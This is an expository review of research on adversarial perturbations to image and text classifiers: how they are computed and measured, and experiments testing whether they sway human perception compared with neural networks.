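# Whether adversarial changes to images and text alter what people understand, and how far human and machine robustness differ

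## What adversarial perturbations are and how their effect on people is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or a text, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or a particular answer chosen in advance. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a probability for each category on a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed them so slightly that the originals and copies were hard to tell apart. In one published set, the network labelled every copy an ostrich.

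In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, classified the result as a gibbon. This became the standard illustration of an adversarial perturbation. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) later noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the pattern is weaker than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file, so such a file cannot store it.

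*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a text example, the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing "film" to "films" reverses the label assigned by BERT, a language model adapted here to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Presumably a reader would still take the altered review as advice to skip the film, just as a viewer would still see a panda in the altered image. For years most researchers assumed this without testing it. They can test it by showing the same altered material to people and models.

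### How a perturbation is found

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 150,528 values in all. Image files store each value as a brightness level from 0 to 255. Many papers rescale this range to between 0 and 1, so a change of one level is 1/255, or about 0.004.

A targeted perturbation pushes the model towards a particular category, the target class. Starting from a photograph X, say of a cat, and the target class "dog", a program searches for an altered image X_adv that solves this problem:

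minimise −log P(y_target | X_adv), subject to ‖X_adv − X‖∞ ≤ ε

P is the probability that the model assigns to the target class. Its negative logarithm is 6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand, 0.7 at one half and zero at certainty, so making it small makes the model confident that the cat is a dog. The second part of the formula limits the change, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation size. Elsayed and colleagues set the largest change to exactly ε. The more common version, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also uses, allows it to be anything up to ε.

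The search relies on the gradient, which has one number for each of the 150,528 values, measuring how fast the quantity in the formula would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Networks learn by the same kind of calculation, so it takes little compute. The program nudges every value in the helpful direction, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step is often enough, in which the program computes the gradient once and moves every value up or down by the full ε. The same procedure produces an untargeted perturbation when the aim is to lower the probability of the correct class, whatever the model answers instead. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it, rather than fixing a limit on the change.

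Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can alter a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 150,528 input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. If every value moves by one brightness level (1/255 of the full range), up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by 150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01, or about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength changes the total far less, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for the same method to work.

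Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with computed perturbations on images of handwritten digits. The network still classified about half the images correctly under random noise that left the digits hardly readable, but computed perturbations roughly one-sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero. An adversarial perturbation's effect on the model comes from its direction, meaning the specific pattern of changes across pixels, even though that pattern may look like noise to a person.

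### Two measures of size

The maximum norm, written ‖·‖∞ in the formula, is the largest change to any one value. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) uses it on the 0 to 255 scale, where ε = 2 means that no red, green or blue value may change by more than two levels. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) uses it on the 0 to 1 scale.

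A change of 2 brightness levels in one paper and a Euclidean norm of 30 in another are not directly comparable, but the conversion is simple if the change is spread evenly over the image. If each of 150,528 values changes by the same amount, the Euclidean norm is that amount times the square root of 150,528, which is about 388. A change of 2 brightness levels therefore gives a norm of 388 × 2/255, or about 3. A norm of 30 allows each value to change by 30/388, or 0.077, which is about 20 brightness levels.

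| Change to every value, in levels (0 to 255) | The same change on a 0 to 1 scale | Euclidean norm on a 0 to 1 scale, 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 24.3 |
| 19.7 | 0.077 | 30 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 48.7 |

For scale, 388 is also the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, and Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, at about 130. The conversion does not hold for every perturbation. A Euclidean norm of 30 could also come from 300 pixels turning from black to white while the other 49,876 stay the same, which would give the largest possible maximum norm. The same change per value also produces a larger Euclidean norm in a larger image. An epsilon reported without its pixel scale is ambiguous. The panda's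 was 0.007, which is nearly two levels of an 8-bit image on a 0 to 1 scale, but Goodfellow and colleagues equate it with one level, the smallest step, because GoogLeNet converts pixel values to a different range.

Neither norm measures how different two images look. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) computed large perturbations that don't change a model's correct answer, and matched each with random noise of the same Euclidean norm. A second classifier still recognised 49% of the images with computed perturbations but only about 15% of those with noise. That classifier is a crude substitute for a person, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a perturbation's norm is an unreliable measure of how visible it is.

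### Standard models, robust models and transfer

A standard model is a classifier trained only on ordinary images. A robust model has also undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarially perturbed images with their correct labels, to keep its answers the same when the input changes slightly. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a network's error rate on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

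A classifier is robust only relative to a stated norm and perturbation size. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four strong robust classifiers, all trained against perturbations with a maximum norm of 4/255. The models correctly classified 71% to 80% of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their accuracy fell to between 42% and 62% under a demanding attack at the same 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues trained robust models at Euclidean norms of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to compute perturbations, some with norms above 30, well outside the range the models were trained to withstand.

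A perturbation transfers when it affects a system that wasn't used to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer from the start, but it was weaker than the original effect. Perturbations that made one small digit classifier fail every time caused error rates of 2% to 29% in five others. Every experiment on people is a test of transfer, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. Researchers instead compute the perturbation on neural networks and then test whether it affects people. Several use many networks at once, because a perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to work on another system.

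### The dispute over "imperceptible"

Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible, and Borji still gives this as the classical definition in 2026. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and altered inputs as seeming identical to the human eye, and Reznik and colleagues describe changes that leave an image looking the same to observers.

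Elsayed and colleagues object that requiring the perturbation to be imperceptible settles by definition whether adversarial examples can fool people, which experiments should determine. If a perturbed picture of a cat makes someone answer "dog", that person has perceived something different, so the picture would not count as an adversarial example. Defining an adversarial example as any input on which a model departs from human judgement creates the same problem, because people's answers cannot depart from human judgement in general. Elsayed and colleagues therefore require only that the input be designed to cause a mistake, and they count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image.

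Elsayed and colleagues' definition assumes that the change is too small to turn the picture into a picture of something else. They check this against the judgment of people who can look for as long as they like, which suits an experiment whose subjects see each image only briefly. The check doesn't work when the subjects also have unlimited time, because their judgment is then the standard being used to test them. Elsayed and colleagues concede that such experiments would need a better standard of truth than human labels. Large perturbations also make the definition hard to apply. If nearly everyone reports a dog in what used to be a picture of a frog, we could call this a shared error or say that the picture now shows a dog, and counting answers won't settle which is right. A cleaner definition would identify the perturbation by its purpose, which is to change a model's answer, and leave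 its effect on people open.

Changes to text can rarely be invisible. A pixel's brightness can change by less than the eye can resolve, but words are discrete, with no half-step between "film" and "films", so a reader with both versions can always find the difference. The exception is a change in encoding. Computers store characters as numerical codes, and some distinct codes look the same (the Latin and Cyrillic letter "a" in most fonts), while others are invisible. Swapping or inserting such codes changes the model's input and can leave the page looking exactly as before.

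Attacks on words typically work by trying out synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. The changes can be visible, but for the attack to be valid, readers must still give the altered text the label or the meaning of the original. Morris and colleagues list this among several constraints that an attack may have to meet, along with correct grammar, a limit on the number of changed characters and an unsuspicious appearance. Turning Shakespeare's "summer's day" into a "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning. A change that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but not always. In a task of telling modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

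### Four outcomes in people, and the tasks that measure them

A perturbation can affect a person in several ways, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another. The mildest effect is that people notice the perturbation. Detectability is how often they can tell that someone has altered an input, or where. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each shown untouched and with perturbations of maximum norm 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Morris and colleagues asked judges a similar question about a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences, where 50% correct would mean that they could not tell the difference. People can notice a perturbation without misreading the content, as when someone sees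 speckle on a photograph of a panda but has no doubt that it shows a panda.

People may also lean slightly towards another answer, whether or not they notice anything. Researchers measure this with a forced-choice task, in which participants must pick one of the answers on offer. For example, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and allowed only "cat" or "dog" as answers. Both answers are wrong, so participants should pick the target class, "dog", half the time if the perturbation has no influence.

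Recategorising, in which a person names a different category although the right one is available, is a much bigger effect. Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds and then offered nine labelled buttons, including the correct one. Random pressing would hit any given target about 11% of the time. Viewers had to press a button even when they couldn't identify the image, so answers concentrated on the target class are better evidence of recategorising than a fall in accuracy. Borji adds a "cannot tell" button, which separates recognition from lucky guesses, and Reznik and colleagues have participants mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

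Adversarial changes to text may alter the meaning readers take from it. To measure this, Morris and colleagues ask readers to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the changes preserve a passage's meaning, and propose an average of 4 as the pass mark. They avoid asking whether two passages are "similar" because sentences that differ by one word can seem similar but have opposite meanings.

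A forced choice can reveal an influence that leaves ordinary understanding intact. Veerabadran and colleagues distinguish the predominant signal in an image, which shows what the picture is of, from the subordinate signal, which is the perturbation. When someone is asked to name a perturbed picture of an omelette, the predominant signal decides the answer. In their check, people made few errors in naming single images even at a maximum norm of 16 levels. In a forced choice, people instead see two copies of the same omelette picture, one perturbed towards "cat", and are asked which looks more like a cat. Since both copies show the same omelette, any consistent preference must come from the difference between them.

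Even very weak influences can be measured this way, given enough answers. If a perturbation makes people choose the target in 4 of every 100 answers and the other 96 split evenly, people choose the target 52% of the time. With 100 independent answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 52% can't be distinguished from chance, but with 10,000 the standard error falls to half a point and 52% is clearly above chance.

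A lean toward one answer is hard to interpret. The perturbation might blur or cover what people need to see, so researchers compare it with the same perturbation flipped upside down or left to right before it is added to the image. Flipping keeps the perturbation's norm but breaks its alignment with the picture. The answer options also limit what the result can show. If the only choices are "cat" and "dog", a participant who thinks the image resembles something else can't report it, and one who answers "cat" may have seen nothing catlike.

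## Photographs seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first test of whether adversarial perturbations made to fool machines also affect people. They showed each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, partly to make small effects measurable. Given enough time, almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so a perturbation could make a cat look slightly more like a dog without causing any wrong answers. After such a brief look, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so even a weak influence can measurably change the number of mistakes.

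Elsayed and colleagues also showed the photographs briefly to make human vision work more like the networks they used. Those networks pass information in one direction, from the pixels to the answer, whereas the brain's visual areas also send signals back to earlier stages. The researchers expected a very brief view to leave little time for this feedback.

### Ten networks and an artificial retina

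The perturbations came from an ensemble of ten networks, whose answers a program combined. The networks had six different designs and were all trained on ImageNet. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", are too narrow for most people to name, so the researchers merged some of them into six familiar categories, in three pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

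To combine the networks, the program took the geometric mean of their probabilities:

P_ens(y | X) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σ_k log P_k(y | X) )

P_k is the probability that network k assigns to category y for image X. The search then worked as it would for a single network, in steps of two brightness levels and with a maximum norm of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. For the main comparison, the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

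The researchers expected the ensemble to help because earlier work had found that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. Perturbations that have to work on many networks, or from many viewing angles, also sometimes contain features that people recognise. An early version of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat perturbed towards "dog", which looks more like a dog as the ensemble grows from one network to ten. However, the researchers had picked a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and they did not test whether participants saw the same effect.

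The other aid to transfer was a "retinal layer", which blurs the image before it reaches each network. The human eye sees fine detail only within about 5 degrees of the centre of gaze, and its resolution falls off steadily beyond that. The program calculated each pixel's distance from the centre of gaze, using the picture's size and the viewer's distance, and set the amount of blur from measurements of the macaque visual system. Without this step, the search might put much of the perturbation into fine texture near the picture's edges, where a person looking at the centre could not see it. Because gradients can pass through the blur, the search would instead tend to produce changes that survive it.

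Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both aids mattered, but they did not test people on images made without them. Veerabadran and colleagues later concluded that the retinal layer was not essential, because they did not detect a reliably strong increase in the effect on people's choices when they used it.

Before showing the images to people, the researchers tested them on two networks left out of the ensemble. The perturbations succeeded against these networks in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the categories and the condition. One of the two networks had been adversarially trained, but the training gave it little protection against these perturbations.

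### The task and its controls

The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dim room. In each trial they looked at a cross in the centre, and then a photograph about 15 centimetres square appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns, called a mask, followed for 20 milliseconds each to cut short the brain's processing of the picture. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Answering quickly did not bring the next trial sooner, so they gained nothing by rushing. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials, and each session used only one pair of categories.

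Some photographs were clean and others carried a perturbation towards the opposite category in the pair. Before adding the perturbations, the researchers compressed the brightness of every photograph into the range 40 to 215, which left room for a change of 32 levels in either direction. They included the clean photographs so that a difference in contrast could not explain a difference in accuracy. They also removed pictures whose colours hinted at the category, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs.

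To control for loss of image quality, the researchers also showed photographs to which they had added the perturbation upside down. The two test networks assigned at most 1.5% of these images to the target class. If people make more errors with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, a general loss of image quality cannot fully explain their errors.

The flipped control does not rule out the possibility that upright perturbations cause errors by hiding useful details. An upright perturbation can fall exactly on the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the outline of an ear, while a flipped one will usually miss them. People might then make more errors with the upright perturbation because they have lost evidence for "cat", without seeing anything doglike.

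In the last condition, both available answers were wrong, as when participants had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, so the perturbation could only affect which wrong answer they chose. The researchers used equal numbers of perturbations towards each category, so even someone who always pressed the same button would choose the target class only half the time. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would also give people no obvious reason to favour whichever class was the target. This condition is therefore better evidence than the error rates that perturbations can steer people towards a particular class, although it used a larger perturbation of 40 levels and the images had to fool only seven of the ten networks.

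### Accuracy, choices and response times

When neither answer was correct, participants chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues show the rates in a graph and report numbers only for the significance tests.

When the correct answer was available, perturbed photographs produced more errors than clean ones. The early version of the paper also counts how many participants followed the pattern:

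| Pair of categories | Participants | Less accurate on perturbed than on clean photographs | Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped-control photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column matters most because it compares perturbations of equal strength. Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped control was clear for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (both p < 0.001), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). About a third of the entries in that column show a difference in the opposite direction, as expected for a small effect measured with a limited number of trials per person.

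When both answers were wrong, people answered fastest for the pair on which the perturbations had most influence and slowest for the pair on which they had least. Elsayed and colleagues report a perfect inverse correlation, but it rests on only three points, one for each pair. A more informative breakdown within the pairs shows that people leaned reliably towards the target class when they answered quickly, but not when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that an effective perturbation made people more confident. Slow answers may also have come more often from people who had seen too little and were guessing.

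When the correct answer was available, people tended to be slower on perturbed photographs than on clean or flipped-control ones, though only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers suggested that features of the real animal and of the target class competed, which lowered confidence. A photograph of an aeroplane has no catlike features to compete with the doglike ones a perturbation adds. This explanation fits both results, but the researchers formed it after seeing them.

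A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether the choice of categories explained the results, since cats and dogs look alike when seen for an instant. That resemblance would cause errors on clean and flipped-control photographs too, so it cannot explain the difference between conditions, but it may have made it easier for the perturbations to change people's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether people would misidentify a cat perturbed towards something that looks nothing like one.

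### The same data in 2023

The first experiment that Veerabadran and colleagues describe in 2023, with 38 participants, is the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues rather than a replication. The monitor, the exposure times and the numbers of participants for the three pairs (35, 24 and 32) are the same, and Veerabadran and colleagues write in their data statement that Elsayed and colleagues first presented the experiment. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence about brief viewing.

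In the later paper, perturbed photographs raised people's error rate by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). In the same comparison, the two test networks' accuracy fell by between 72 and 89 points. The networks could give answers outside the pair, so the measures are not identical, but even with the time limit, people were far less vulnerable than the networks to the same images.

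Veerabadran and colleagues are also more cautious about the cause. Participants had only two buttons to choose from, so they may have sensed only that a picture was a poor example of a cat and pressed the other button. The 2023 analysis of this experiment leaves out the condition in which both answers were wrong, the part of the original design that best addresses this concern.

Their other concern is that a perturbation of 32 levels might hide details that people need. To test this, they repeated the cat-and-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped control. A longer look can't restore hidden detail, so they accept that its loss may explain some of the original effect. The informal descriptions in the 2018 paper make this plausible. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that some perturbations broke up the edges of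 objects, while others strengthened edges, altered textures or exploited dark regions, where a small change in brightness is easier to see.

Another possible explanation for the online result is that a perturbation that adds doglike features keeps misleading some people even when they have time to look. Error rates alone can't separate the two explanations, because both would lead people to answer "dog".

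### Brief viewing and feedback in the brain

Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations influenced people who saw a picture for a moment, but generally did not change the answers of people with unlimited time. The researchers inferred that feedback between visual areas and sideways connections within them contribute to human robustness. If the brain uses these connections to correct a misleading first impression, engineers might make networks more robust by adding something similar. The researchers also offered another explanation, that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable to a different set of perturbations, which a search on one-way networks would not find.

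There is little evidence for the contrast between brief and long viewing. Everyone in the main experiment saw the pictures briefly, and the researchers did not vary the exposure time, although a reviewer had suggested it. To test long viewing, they asked 13 people by email about a single perturbed photograph of a spider. None of the 13 called it a snake, whereas four of the six people who had seen it briefly did. In slides for a talk in September 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) conclude that transfer "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. The online control from 2023 is a better test, with 50 people and many photographs, and it found a gap of 4.6 points with no time limit. That is within the range estimated for brief viewing, although the online participants used their own screens and saw only cats and dogs.

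The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the study by Gaziv and colleagues, reports a later experiment that varied viewing time from about 17 to 800 milliseconds. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of 20 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is about 13 brightness levels if spread evenly over the picture. They disrupted people's answers at a largely stable rate across viewing times, with at most a modest increase at the shortest times. If feedback quickly corrected the errors, the rate should have dropped as viewing time increased.

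Most of the perturbations in that test came from robust models, which produce much more effective changes than the standard networks in the 2018 ensemble, so feedback may still help against weaker perturbations. Even a clear drop in the effect with longer viewing would not show that feedback was responsible, because extra time also lets people move their eyes and examine each part of the picture at full resolution. Separating these explanations would require disrupting feedback while keeping the gaze fixed, and neither the 2018 experiment nor its online control did this.

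In the 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues also used perturbations that they knew participants could notice, choosing a size of 32 levels to give transfer the best chance. In ordinary viewing, no mask follows a photograph, and a person who is unsure can look again. The experiment's effect of a few percentage points is therefore weak evidence of how perturbations affect someone looking at a picture at leisure. Veerabadran and colleagues later used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels, shown in pairs of nearly identical photographs that stayed on the screen until people answered.

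## Pairs of nearly identical photographs seen without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked them to compare the copies, for example by choosing which picture of an omelette looked more cat-like. Participants worked online, on their own computers, and pressed a key for left or right. Each person completed 104 trials, including eight attention checks with obvious answers, such as whether an unaltered picture of a dog or one of a cat looked more cat-like. The researchers ended the task early for anyone who failed one check (two in Experiment 4) and discarded that person's answers.

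The perturbations came from six ImageNet networks and changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, so the Euclidean norm on a 0 to 1 scale was at most 3.5 for the smallest perturbations and 28 for the largest. Because the researchers could not control how far people sat from their screens or how large the pictures appeared, they searched for perturbations that still worked on the networks after the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk by up to half or shifted by up to a quarter of its width.

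### Three pairings and their weaknesses

Experiment 2 used photographs that already showed the target class. One copy of a cat picture carried a perturbation that raised the networks' confidence in "cat", and the other carried one that lowered it. Asking people which copy looks more like a cat makes sense, since both show one. However, one perturbation might sharpen the picture and the other blur it. People who preferred the sharper cat would then agree with the networks without responding to anything specific to cats.

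In Experiment 3, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph of something other than a cat. One copy carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right, so the two patterns had identical strength and texture. But in a separate control experiment, people found the copies with the unflipped perturbation more distorted, so participants in Experiment 3 might have picked whichever copy looked worse. The researchers report that perceived distortion did not drive the choices, but Experiment 3 alone can't establish this.

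In Experiment 4, one copy of the omelette was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". For the same pair, the researchers asked in some blocks of trials which copy was more cat-like, and in others which was more truck-like. Someone who always picks the more distorted copy agrees with the networks on one question and disagrees on the other, scoring 50% overall. Always picking the sharper copy, the brighter copy or the one on the left also gives 50%. People can score higher only if their answers change with the question.

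The drawback is that the question makes little sense, since no omelette looks like a truck, and people may interpret it in different ways. This confusion should pull the results towards 50%, so it could hide an influence but is unlikely to create one in the predicted direction.

The choice of classes limits the conclusion, because each of the four pairs set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A person who sensed only that one copy had slightly furrier textures and the other slightly straighter lines could score above chance on all four. The experiment therefore shows that people pick up something relevant to the question, but it could be as general as "animal". A pair such as cat and dog would be a stricter test.

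### Two points against thirty-five

In all three experiments, people chose the copy that the networks predicted more often than chance.

| Experiment | The two copies, with "cat" as an example | Participants | How often people chose the predicted copy, all sizes together (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat photograph, perturbed towards and away from "cat" | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | Another photograph, perturbed towards "cat", and with the same perturbation flipped | 396 | 55–57% |
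| 4 | Another photograph, perturbed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

About 100 people saw each target class or pair of classes. The tendency to choose the predicted copy was stronger for some classes than for others, but it was reliably above chance in all twelve groups and grew with the size of the perturbation in every experiment. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials at the smallest size, 2 levels. The average over all four sizes was 55% to 57%, so the rate for the three larger sizes together must have been roughly 56% to 59%.

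If the 96 scored trials were divided evenly among the four sizes, each person judged 24 pairs at the 2-level size. At 52%, they chose the predicted copy about 12.5 times on average, compared with 12 by guessing. Together, the 389 participants gave about 9,300 answers at that size, enough to measure such a small difference.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested a network that they had not used to compute the perturbations. Like the participants, it chose between two copies, and they measured its responses at two levels.

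| Experiment 4, perturbations of 2 levels | Chose the predicted copy | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 2 points |
| A network not used in the attack | 85.3% | 35.3 points |

This comparison is fairer than the one from brief viewing, where the networks could give answers that people could not. Here, people and networks both chose between two options, and the perturbations had to transfer to both. The researchers point out that people who stop paying attention answer at random, which lowers their score. But inattention could explain the whole gap only if people had ignored the pictures on about 94% of trials, and the attention checks would have caught that.

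The researchers also tested whether the images that most affected a network not used in the attack were the ones that most affected people. They found a weak tendency, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match). Each image received only about two dozen answers, so the human scores are noisy and the true relation may be stronger.

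In a talk called *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, put the bias for changes of 2 levels at "2 to 3%". He showed the audience one pair with a change of that size and asked which image looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the predicted image. If everyone voted, that is a split of 60 to 40, much larger than the experiments found. But people in an audience can see each other's hands, and he did not ask which image looked more like a truck, the question that makes Experiment 4 convincing.

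No other laboratory appears to have repeated the paired task. The study closest to a replication, by Gaziv and colleagues, found that people were only very weakly sensitive to small perturbations computed on standard models. However, its participants named single images, and that measure is not precise enough to confirm or refute a two-point lean. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, January 2024) amended the credits for one figure and added missing references, and neither change affects the results.

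### What people see in a single altered picture

People made few errors in naming single altered pictures even when the perturbation was 16 levels, eight times the size at which the paired task detected a bias. This result matters more than the 52% figure for judging whether these perturbations change what people think a picture shows.

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), by two of the researchers, describes how the task felt. Neither picture looked anything like a cat, and participants typically said their choices seemed arbitrary. Elsayed and Mozer suggest that a person may see a vase of flowers while "some activity in the brain" supplies a hint of cat. This is a conjecture, because the experiments recorded key presses and not brain activity.

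Naming a picture may be too crude a test of what people perceive. Lepori and Firestone argue in *Can You Hear Me Now?* that much of what people know from perception is latent, incomplete or something they can't report, so direct questions can make human and machine perception look more different than they are. They make the case with adversarial speech, but it fits these photographs well, because the paired test detected an influence that the naming test missed.

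People's choices can shift, however, without anything looking different to them. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* describes experiments in which people also reproduced what they had seen. Changing how often each answer was correct, or what it paid, had no effect on the reproductions. According to the paper, no measure can be guaranteed to capture experience alone, because the way people decide and respond may also affect it. Experiment 4 rules out a fixed preference for one copy, but it can't show whether the "cat" copy looks slightly different or whether the question only changes how people choose when the two copies seem almost equally good answers.

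The naming result may also depend on the kind of picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes the assumption that a perturbation of 8 levels never changes the class that people see. It claims that the perturbations that fooled a classifier combining several resolutions "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way. The claim is based on inspecting examples, with no experiment on participants. The images came from CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so an animal's whole face may occupy a few dozen pixels. A change of 8 levels might well matter more in these images than in a photograph 256 pixels wide.

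### Whether people notice the change

An influence on people's choices is more troubling if they can't tell the picture was altered. Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that more conspicuous perturbations, as judged by a standard measure of image similarity, influenced choices more. Other researchers have directly measured how often people notice perturbations of these sizes.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports a survey of 330 people that used photographs of birds, perturbed to fool one of two standard network designs. Participants first saw two example pairs, each with a clean picture beside a perturbed one, so they knew what to look for. The perturbation was 8 levels in one pair and 1 level in the other. In the survey, they almost always missed 1-level perturbations and did poorly at 2 levels. They identified the perturbed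 pictures more than half the time at 4 levels and more than 80% of the time at 8 levels. These rates may be higher than in ordinary viewing, because each bird appeared in five versions and people could compare them from memory.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test in which participants had to tell each original photograph of a face from a copy with perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning the person's likeness. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which covers attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, participants labelled 50 images, half of them perturbed, as "perturbed" or "clean".

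| Study | What people judged | Detected at 4 levels | At 8 levels | At 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | Single photographs of birds | More than half | More than 80% | Not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Faces, each paired with its original | 35.0% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
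| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Single images, half of them clean | Not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

People detect larger changes more often in every row, but detection rates for a given size vary widely between rows. The face study describes its 35% result at 4 levels as chance performance. But guessing between two pictures would be right half the time, so 35% suggests that people more often took the altered face for the original.

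The method of attack explains some of the disagreement. In a second test from the study of question-answering models, ten people each looked at 40 images perturbed by 16 levels, ten from each of four attack methods. The researchers told them, falsely, that half the images were clean, and asked them to pick out the 20 most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, although all four methods had the same limit on the largest change.

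None of these studies used the perturbations from the paired task, so their rates can only suggest how visible the paired task's perturbations were. At 2 levels, most participants probably saw no difference between the copies, which fits their reports of choosing arbitrarily. At 16 levels, many could probably see a difference, especially with the copies side by side. Noticing a difference isn't enough to tell which copy is the "cat" one, but it gives people something to reason about. The researchers had told participants to use their own judgment, but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's on the same task. When the perturbations were larger, some people may have tried to work out how a machine would answer.

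### Image statistics and edges

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared influence to "higher-order statistics" of natural images. Average brightness and contrast are low-order statistics, which don't depend on how the pixels are arranged. Higher-order statistics describe relationships among many pixels, such as how short edges tend to join into the outline of an ear. A network learns such regularities from millions of photographs, and people presumably learn them from years of looking at the world. A perturbation that strengthens a regularity typical of cats could therefore influence both.

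The researchers compared two kinds of network to test whether the influence depends on a network's design. A convolutional network, whose design was inspired by the visual system, applies the same small filters across a picture and builds up from local detail. A self-attention model, which uses a method first developed for text, divides the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at once. The researchers trained both on the same images, and the networks reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

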